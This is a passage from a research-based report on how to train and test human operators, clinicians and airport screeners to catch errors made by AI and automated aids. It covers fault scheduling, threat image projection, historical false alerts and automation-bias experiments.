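| Replayed failure | Whatever went wrong on the day | As they were on the day, if recorded |
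| Degraded model | Drift, misplaced confidence, wrong diagnoses | Truthful |

### Realistic errors in trauma care

Scripting gives the most control, so a way to write errors that a real AI might make would be useful. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) found one in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, where they simulated an AI that advises clinicians on whether a badly injured child needs a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

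The researchers began with five years of records from a children's hospital and statistical models that predict the need for each treatment. The models rated 28 cases as borderline for one treatment or the other. Two physicians then judged whether the patients had really needed blood, and the researchers dropped four cases on which the two disagreed. They turned 12 of the rest into spoken reports of about a minute and a half, accompanied by a monitor showing vital signs. Clinicians had until 30 seconds after the end of each report to decide on treatment.

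Each clinician handled three cases without AI, three with a display that only organized the patient's information, and six with a display that also gave two recommendations per case, one for each treatment. Of these 12 recommendations, nine were correct and three were wrong. The wrong ones always concerned a treatment that the model had rated as borderline, where a real AI would be most likely to err. Mastrianni and colleagues wanted enough errors to reveal over-reliance but not so many that clinicians would stop trusting the system. They told the clinicians that the system could occasionally make mistakes, but not how often. The reports came from the medical records, so clinicians had independent information to check the recommendations against.

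Clinicians made better decisions with the recommendations than with no AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The wrong ones also seem to have misled few people. The 34 clinicians in the analysis made 102 decisions in cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong. In 31 of these, the clinician finished before the recommendation appeared, so the instructor's injected fault could not affect the decision. In the other 71, the clinician's final answer was wrong 34 times. Clinicians had chosen 26 of those wrong answers before they saw the advice and eight afterward, so at most eight were commission errors.

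The wrong advice may still have done harm by confirming mistakes. Clinicians who had first chosen the wrong answer corrected themselves in 15 of 66 decisions after seeing a correct recommendation, but in only 1 of 27 after seeing a wrong one that agreed with them. Some might have reconsidered if the AI had given no recommendation, although the experiment can't show how many.

An instructor can avoid part of this confusion by logging when the advice appeared, when the operator first committed to an answer and whether the operator changed it. Using borderline cases creates a different problem. Without AI, clinicians got about 56% of these yes-or-no decisions right, hardly better than guessing. When an operator is that uncertain, a wrong answer is weak evidence that they relied too much on the AI.

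Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and decided on doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A scripted AI then recommended its own doses, which were safe for four patients and unsafe (an extreme overdose or underdose) for two. The advice for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust. According to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings.

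Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those for which they asked a senior colleague. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have inflated these figures. Eye-tracking data from half of the physicians also suggest this, since they looked at the chart and the monitor no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had already examined the patient and decided on a dose, so they probably saw at once that the AI's was absurd, which is useful but isn't the same as checking it. They also had no time limit, and they had stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

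The best training faults probably fall between those used in these two experiments. The AI's error should have a believable cause, and a careful operator working without the AI should usually be right. Instructors can find such faults by starting with cases that are borderline for the AI, as Mastrianni and colleagues did, and keeping only those that experienced operators solve unaided.

### A schedule and what it wrongly teaches

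Even realistic faults can mislead if there are too many of them. Suppose an instructor at the plant in the running example plans three one-hour sessions with 30 real events in total. The AI handles 24 correctly, misses two, misdiagnoses two and alerts late for two. The instructor also adds four false alarms. Two misses in 30 events is 6.7%, close to the AI's 5% miss rate at work, so the schedule seems realistic.

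The three-hour session will feel nothing like work to the operator. Assuming 100 checks in an eight-hour shift, the session includes about 38 checks. Thirty are real events, of which the AI catches 28 and misses two. Of the other eight checks, four produce false alarms and four produce no alert. This means 28 of the AI's 32 alerts are real, compared with one in 106 at work. The difference is even larger when the AI raises no alert. It has missed an event in two of those six checks, compared with one in 198,000 at work.

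An operator who learns from these numbers will act on alerts almost automatically and distrust every period without one. Suppose the operator can also check a second, fallible gauge. An abnormal reading multiplies the odds of a real event by ten, and a normal reading divides them by ten. In training, the odds that an alert is real start at 7 to 1. Even after a normal reading, the chance of a real event is 41%, and the operator would be foolish to dismiss the alert. At work, the odds start at 1 to 105. A normal reading lowers the chance to about one in 1,000, and an abnormal one raises it only to 9%. An operator who keeps the simulator habits at the plant may shut down a healthy pump. More likely, after a few weeks of false alarms, they will decide that the training had nothing to do with the job.

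The schedule will also make the operator look better than they are, as frequent planted threats probably did for the airport screeners. Good results will show that the operator can spot a miss, but not that they will still be looking for one in the ninth year.

People pick up error rates from short demonstrations. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new task, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. This effect was modest for a fivefold rise in the error rate. Participants also saw a summary of the results, so they did not have to work out the rate themselves. Operators in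 a simulator see many more examples, but they bring years of experience with the real system.

A fault schedule can easily become predictable, even when the timing of each fault is random. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 50 people who each made four five-minute drives in a simulated self-driving car. At a random moment between the second and fourth minutes, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, sometimes with a warning and sometimes without. The random timing was sensible, but every drive contained the fault, so by the third drive people must have been expecting it. Their trust in automated driving fell over the session. The repeated tailgating certainly gave them reason for some distrust, but the study had no comparison group that drove without faults.

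Extra false alarms and quiet periods can reduce the distortion. They bring the chance that an alert is real, and the chance that silence means nothing is wrong, closer to what they are at work. They can't remove the distortion entirely, because ten years of work contain one miss, about 19 events that the AI catches and 2,000 false alarms. A training schedule that included even one miss and kept all of the right proportions would also have to last ten years.

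The instructor therefore has to give something up, and the miss rate per event is the best candidate. It was the one figure that the original schedule got nearly right, but operators hardly experience it, since they seldom find out about misses at work. What they experience all day is alerts and silences. Suppose the instructor keeps the same six faulty events, cuts the correctly handled ones from 24 to six, raises the number of false alarms to 50 and spreads everything over 12 hours:

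| | Three-hour schedule | Twelve-hour schedule | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 30 | 12 | 2 a year |
| False alarms | 4 | 50 | 200 a year |
| Alerts that are real | 7 in 8 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 106 |
| Silences that hide an event | 1 in 3 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 198,000 |
| Events that the AI misses | 1 in 15 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 20 |

The simulation is still far from real working conditions, but operators now learn that most alerts are false and that usually nothing is wrong when there is no alert. The odds that an alert is real are 21 times what they are at work, down from 735 times. Covering the same six faults now takes everyone nine more hours.

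The two corrections also conflict. Fifty false alarms in 12 hours is about four an hour, compared with one an hour on a real shift, so the extra alarms make the sessions too busy. Bunching them would help, so that some hours contain a string of false alarms and others contain nothing at all. The empty hours are the only part of the program in which an operator's attention can drift as it does at work, though a training manager may see them as a waste of an expensive simulator and will want to cut them first. Live work already has quiet periods, so planting test events in it removes the need to schedule them, but it limits which faults an instructor can safely use.

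Trainees also shouldn't know how many faults to expect, because someone who knows that a course includes two misses can relax after finding both. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) describes a simulator with an error injector that can put an error into any part of a system at a set time, with a set probability. An instructor could similarly plan four misses and give each a 50% chance of happening. Trainees would still meet two on average, but one in 16 would meet none, which makes it harder to compare individuals.

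The three-hour schedule may work well for a course meant to build skill. A trainee who has never seen a wrong diagnosis needs to see several close together, with someone to explain them, and the instructor can say that real failures are much rarer. But the schedule is a poor test of how an operator will behave at work, because only the first of its ten AI errors comes as anything like a surprise. An instructor who wants to know how operators respond when the AI misses something after a long run of good performance should make that miss the first fault they meet, after as long a fault-free period as the budget allows, and leave the practice for later.

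## Injecting test events into live work

Airports avoid the scheduling problem by testing screeners on the job, where quiet periods occur naturally. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners also don't learn a misleading rate of threats, because if they come to expect one every few dozen bags, they will see just as many on the next shift.

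### How threat image projection works

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the steps at a European airport:

1. The software selects a bag at random. This airport aimed for 2.9% of bags, or about one in 34. The usual range is 1–4%.
2. The software merges one of about 1,000 threat images with the bag's X-ray, in a random position. The library shows each object from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.
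3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was fictional.
4. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
5. The software records a hit or a miss.

Airports use TIP partly to counter the prevalence effect, by making threats less rare. TIP also gives screeners feedback, without which they could work for decades and never learn whether they would have noticed a bomb, and it gives managers a hit rate for each screener. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray screen. Some airports also reward or penalize screeners according to their scores.

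The idea predates airport security. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar monitors and industrial inspectors. By December 1995, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a plan for testing TIP, described in Fobes and McAnulty's *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the FAA was introducing the technology at checkpoints.

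It is harder to say how much TIP improves the detection of real threats. One bag in 34 is still rare by the standards of search experiments, so TIP probably weakens the prevalence effect without removing it. The average TIP hit rate at the European airport rose over four years, but every screener there worked with TIP, so there was no comparison group. Experience, training or better hiring could explain the rise. So could familiarity with the images, since most of the library stayed the same from year to year.

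### Whether the images look real

A planted threat tests a screener fairly only if the screener detects the threat itself rather than a flaw in the image. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained artifacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. They judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. About a third had at least one of these problems.

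Most of the flawed images were of trays. When the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had an artifact or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. An X-ray of a cluttered bag often doesn't show which object is on top, so a threat looks natural in more places.

These figures may overstate what screeners notice at work. The raters had an hour's introduction to artifacts and could press a button to reveal the threat. When asked only whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for only 14% of images. On the other hand, screeners can't report flaws that they detect unconsciously, and few have ever seen a real bomb on the screen for comparison.

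Screeners learn to recognize some of the images. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite an ethnographic study in which screeners said they could tell that certain images were planted. Neither study measured how often a screener finds a planted threat only because of a flaw. An obvious gun on a purse makes the test too easy, but the screener still has to find a gun. A bad join between two pictures is worse, because it rewards screeners for looking for a flaw that a real threat won't have.

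Airports could project threats onto trays less often, but if they stopped entirely, screeners might no longer look at trays carefully. They could also prepare whole images of bags with threats inside and discard the unconvincing ones. That works only where the screener can't see the actual bag, such as in a remote screening room.

### How many images a fair score needs

A screener who happens to get easy images will look better than one who gets hard ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest due to luck. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation is real. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises as a test gets longer. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

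r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

Buser and colleagues checked this against 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners and found that it fitted well. The table shows how many planted images each screener would need in half a year.

| Reliability | Suitable for | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about one person | 159 | 324 | 214 |
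| 0.9 | Preferable for such decisions | 357 | 728 | 481 |

The paper's main figure of about 100 images is enough to compare two groups of screeners, but not to decide whether an individual screener needs retraining. A screener who finds 80% of planted threats in the long run will usually score between 72% and 88% on 100 images. If the minimum score were 75%, about one such screener in 11 would fall below it by chance.

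The number of images needed to score screeners reliably doubled over the four years because their scores rose toward 90% and bunched together, so chance accounted for more of the remaining differences. By the last half-year, 82% of screeners had not seen enough images for a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

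A consistent score could still measure the wrong thing. To check, the researchers compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of catching one. This is a moderate difference, which would raise a success rate of 79% to about 85%.

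An earlier study found a weak correlation in one data set and none in another, so this comparison, which is much larger, is the best evidence that TIP scores reflect how well screeners detect threats. However, hit rates were higher in TIP than in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of the threats in TIP will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

TIP scores also leave out false alarms. As Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a hit rate reflects both the ability to see threats and the willingness to report them. The airport couldn't separate the two because screeners also reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water.

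### Planting an error of the AI instead

The X-ray machines in that study had no automated explosives detection, so TIP tested screeners working unaided. With a detector that draws red frames, the same software could test how screeners respond to the detector's errors. The table compares what such tests would require in baggage screening and in the plant from the running example.

| Planted error | In baggage screening | In a process plant |
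|---|---|---|
| Miss | Add a fictional bomb without a frame | Show falling flow on the gauges but raise no alert |
| False alarm | Put a frame around a harmless object | Raise an alert while the gauges read normally |
| Wrong diagnosis | Add a fictional bomb and frame something else | Show falling flow and blame a healthy valve |
| If the operator responds | The screener presses a button and sees that it was a test | The operator may alter a running plant |

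To test whether plant operators catch a fault that the AI misses, testers must either display false gauge readings, which could hide a real fault that began at the same time, or suppress a genuine alert, which nobody could justify for a test. In a hospital, even a planted false alarm could call a rapid response team away from a patient who needs it. Live injection therefore suits work that comes in separate cases that can each wait a few seconds, such as bags, scans or entries in a security log. Simulators are better for continuous processes.

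"Alarm-only viewing" of baggage would rule out planted misses, because screeners would never see the bags that contained them.

No sector appears to routinely plant an AI aid's errors in live work, but there are some near precedents. For the FAA, Maguire and Dunn evaluated TIP on the CTX 5000, a checked-bag scanner that detects explosives automatically, but TIP plants threats, not detector errors. Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) described a plan to superimpose threats on live security-camera images. Evans and colleagues' mammography study came closer in one way, because the 100 cases they slipped into a hospital's workload carried overlays from detection software. Researchers could alter such overlays to plant a miss, as long as they intercepted the radiologist's report before anyone acted on it.

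Planting test events would make an operator's performance much faster to measure. Suppose a job similar to baggage screening had the error rates of the running example, with one real miss in ten years, and a manager planted one miss every five shifts, or 40 a year. To show that they catch more than 90% of misses, an operator would then need to catch every one for about nine months instead of 290 years.

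Planted errors could also damage trust in the AI, as Bainbridge warned. Telling operators immediately that an error was a test might limit the damage, since they could then disregard it when judging the AI. But planting 40 misses a year creates another problem, because when an operator finds an event that the AI hasn't flagged, the odds are 400 to 1 that it is a test.

### When people confuse tests with reality

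Real threats are even rarer for airport screeners, since almost every bomb they see is fictional. Buser and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no fictional threat. That assumption is wrong, because a suspicious object that isn't a test may be a real bomb. They recommend frequent covert tests partly because these remind screeners that a threat can be physically present.

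The opposite mistake closed the checkpoints at Atlanta's airport for two hours in April 2006. AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown* reports that a screener saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, but nothing happened. Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* recounts that staff searched the bags on the conveyor by hand and found no explosive. The shutdown was expensive, but the staff were right to treat the image as real because no message had identified it as a test.

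On November 9, 1979, data from a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for such attacks, and at other command centers. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

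Officers began to doubt the warning within about a minute, because they could compare it with other sources. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars had detected none and the warning satellites had detected no launches. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, a conference of senior officers concluded that the warning was false. These details come from the defense secretary's report to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

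The defense secretary, Harold Brown, found the episode reassuring overall because people had overridden a computer's mistake under severe pressure. But he was reporting on his own department, and other accounts are less reassuring. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from telephoning the president when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials might have reacted more strongly if the false warning had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

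Test software had somehow fed its output to the regular display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both were at fault.

The Hawaii missile alert of January 13, 2018, began with a drill. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency played staff a recording that included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also the text of a real alert, with the phrase "this is not a drill". One officer believed the threat was real and sent the alert to phones and broadcasters across the state at 8:07 a.m. In a written statement, he said he heard the second phrase but not the first, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.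 He declined to be interviewed by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), so investigators could not check this account. Colleagues who heard the same recording knew it was a drill.

The drill took place during a change of shift. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that the incoming supervisor had expected the outgoing shift to run the drill, so nobody was supervising the officer. The Hawaii agency first corrected the alert publicly after 13 minutes, on social media. It took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system itself, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

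In 1979, false data reached people doing real work, and in Hawaii, a drill participant had access to the real controls. Neither warning system had a learned component, but the same confusion could arise with an AI.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to keep tests off the live system. NORAD built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), and the FCC recommended that emergency agencies practice in a closed environment. TIP runs tests on the live system by design, so airports have to rely on other protections.

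One safeguard is to limit what an operator can do alone. A screener who believes a fictional bomb is real can usually do nothing worse than press a button. The Hawaii officer, however, could alert the whole state alone, and McGinnis concluded that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the mistake. A second approval also delays genuine warnings, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

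Anyone who plants an AI error in live work should keep at least one independent source accurate throughout the test, so the operator can find out what is really happening. The satellites and radars provided this check in 1979. Whoever runs the test should end it at once if a real event begins.

Test messages should also look different from real ones wherever the test allows it. *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (Civil Beat, 2018) reported that after Hawaii's false missile alert, the FCC advised agencies not to use "this is not a drill" in drills. NORAD used to check its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD then changed the format, according to Hart and Goldwater's *Recent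 False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers at the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed a stretch of false data.

A surprise test can't carry a label, because its value depends on the operator not knowing. So the operator needs a firm rule to treat every event as real until a message identifies it as a test, even if that message never arrives. Someone outside the test should know its schedule and have a rehearsed way to stop it and to correct any false alert through the channels used to send it. Hawaii's checklist had no such procedure. With an AI monitoring system, that person should also make sure engineers remove the planted events from the records before retraining the model, or it may learn from them as if they were real.

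## What operators learn from meeting failures in training

Injecting AI errors into training takes time and money, so an instructor needs to know whether experiencing them makes operators better at catching later errors. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and several colleagues published between 2006 and 2012. The researchers had engineering students use an automated aid and planned every error it made. Some students encountered errors in advance, while others only heard that errors were possible.

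### A simulated spacecraft

The experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically control oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions until a fault occurs, such as a stuck valve or a broken sensor. An aid then raises an alarm, gives a diagnosis and proposes a remedy. A repair takes a minute and works only if the diagnosis is right, and meanwhile someone has to control the faulty subsystem manually. Participants also have two side tasks, such as writing down the carbon dioxide level every minute, so they always have other work to do besides checking the aid.

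All the readings needed to check the aid are available but hidden. Clicking on a tank, flow meter or graph reveals it for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore count how often people checked and compare this with the readings that each diagnosis called for. This let them judge complacency whether or not anything went wrong.

### Training on misses

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing a diagnostic aid's misses in training helps people catch later ones. Their 24 students (23 in the analysis) first spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid. Everyone was told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half of them and missed two of the ten for the rest. Participants in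 the second group wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes. Without this feedback, someone who overlooked a miss might never have learned of it.

The test that followed had 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and two misses in training |
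|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before the first nine faults | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second miss | 22% | 18% |

The group that received only a warning caught up after one miss. At work, however, the first miss may flood the plant, and the operator in the running example would wait another ten years for the second. Training seems to have let operators experience their first failure where it could do no harm. Most operators will meet very few misses in a career, so an advantage that lasts only until the first one could still be most of the possible benefit.

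The experiment was small. The percentages correspond to 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11 at the first miss, so a couple of people in the warning-only group are missing from the count. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be quite different. The training took place on the same day as the test, with an aid that had just missed one fault in five. Participants therefore had good reason to expect another miss within the hour, unlike an operator who sees two real events a year.

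Both groups received the warning, so the experiment measures what experience adds to a warning but can't show that a warning has no effect.

### Why a wrong diagnosis is a separate lesson

Experiencing misses in training did not help participants reject the wrong diagnosis at the end. Overall, 74% accepted it and sent the wrong repair order, with almost no difference between the groups.

The comparison between groups is weaker here because everyone had by then met two misses during the test. The first nine faults give a cleaner comparison, since the aid had not yet made an error in the test. On those faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. So the misses in training had made people more watchful while the aid was silent, but had not detectably changed how they treated its diagnoses.

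An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) found the reverse pattern. According to Bahner and colleagues, people who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned. They did not check more often while the aid was silent. This second finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less weight on its own, but the results of the two experiments fit together well.

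| Failure met beforehand | Checking while the aid is silent | Checking its diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | More | No change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No change | More |

A 2016 experiment extended this to a test one week after training. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with automatic fault repair. The automation worked perfectly for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another, and missed faults for a third. In the test, everyone met both kinds of failure. Participants made many more errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with misses met a misdiagnosis. Perhaps they had learned in training that the system was right whenever it reported a fault. The misses had given them reason to rely less on its silence, but no reason to comply less with its reports.

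Operators therefore need to experience failures of each of the AI's functions. Bahner and colleagues recommend this for training in general. In the pump example, this means at least one session in which flow falls without an alert and another in which the alert identifies the wrong part as the cause. If the software also shows a confidence figure or recommends a remedy, those should sometimes be wrong too.

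The researchers don't regard this specificity as a defect. An operator who knows that the AI overlooks slow leaks but rarely misnames a cause can spend their limited time watching for leaks. It's unclear, though, how finely people make such distinctions. Someone who has once followed a false "stuck valve" diagnosis might check every diagnosis afterward, or only those about valves. But Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found in 1996 that distrust did spread from one function of a system to another, so an instructor shouldn't assume that a lesson about misses will leave operators' trust in the AI's diagnoses unchanged.

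### One failure beforehand

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) studied 88 students to look more closely at wrong diagnoses. This time the alarm always worked, and the aid carried out the repair itself once the participant accepted its diagnosis. All participants had passed a test on finding faults by hand. They were told that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check it.

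For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct | After 20 correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Experiencing a single earlier failure cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. This is the most encouraging result in the series, but it is fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more person in the second row had made the error.

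Nearly all of the benefit also comes from the column for five correct diagnoses. After 20, which is closer to real work, the count was three against two. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit had faded, and the records of what people checked suggest that it hadn't. Over two hours, people who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed and the others opened 92.0%, and neither figure changed significantly. The extra checking didn't measurably slow people down.

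Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses, but checking stayed high throughout. An instructor who used a trust questionnaire to find out whether the training had worn off would probably get the wrong answer.

The second experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) uses the same 88 students, so it isn't a replication. The first experiment, unlike the others, included a group without an aid. Of its 56 students, 42 used one of three versions of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Despite a warning, 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who diagnosed the same fault unaided, 13 got it right. The fault was therefore not hard to identify, so most of the errors must have come from the aid.

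In that experiment, people also checked less thoroughly when checking took the most effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. Users of the most automated version skipped the most steps on these complex faults. If trainers inject only wrong diagnoses that a glance at one gauge would expose, they leave out the cases that operators are least likely to check thoroughly.

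### Looking without seeing

This kind of training is meant to make people check. But in the first of the 2012 experiments, 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

Click timings showed that people who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the people who missed it had kept up the routine of checking but stopped taking in what they saw.

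To test this, the researchers stopped the simulation in the later experiment as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Six of the 11 people who accepted it had skipped necessary readings. The other five had opened all of them, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall the readings.

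Some of the four may have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. Either way, they resemble the people in Landman's banking experiments who misread an artificial horizon because they expected something else.

This limits what an instructor can learn from eye tracking or click logs, since these four people would have scored perfectly on both. Asking trainees to state each reading, and what it would be if the AI were wrong, would be a better test. It might also be better training, because a person who has just said "if the bearing has failed, the motor current will be high" has to check the current to complete the reasoning. The Berlin group did not try this.

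### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The review came out in the same year as the experiment with 88 students, and Manzey was one of the review's two authors, so it can't be that one research group was unaware of the other.

Meeting failures in training does not eliminate errors. After meeting misses in training, 18% of people still overlooked the next one, and after meeting a wrong diagnosis, 4.5% still followed another. Training is still useful, and by 2012 Manzey and colleagues were writing that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

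Everyone in the Berlin experiments of 2008 to 2012 was told to check the aid, but between 20% and 74% of the people who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before followed the first one it gave. Experiencing one or two failures was more effective than the instructions, at least for the function that failed. The review's pessimism therefore seems justified for instructions but overstated for practice with failures.

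It is uncertain whether any of this applies to working operators. Manzey and colleagues point out that over-reliance normally develops over months or years, but they had to induce it in a few hours. A student whose aid has been right 20 times in an afternoon may be easier to alert than an operator whose AI has been right for years.

### Doctors with AI training

Recent trials have tested professionals who use language models, but their training was mostly instruction. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians,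 the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Participants who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was also right less often, by 18 points. These figures are averages over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice was sound, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the other three. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

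So 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may come from the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The Berlin experiment did have an unaided group, which showed that people would have solved the problem on their own.

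The same group then tested a change to the display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with the newer ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which were again deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light color for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Those who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

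Training had evidently left room for improvement. A warning attached to one recommendation directs the physician's attention to it, which a general instruction to be critical can't do. But the benefit may be smaller for errors an AI makes naturally. Other models can probably spot an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they would have made themselves, and a green light on a shared error could make matters worse. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

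Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a case to work through before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Someone else has to tell them, so the researchers recommend a debriefing led by teachers. Bahner and colleagues' participants needed feedback on the misses they had overlooked for the same reason.

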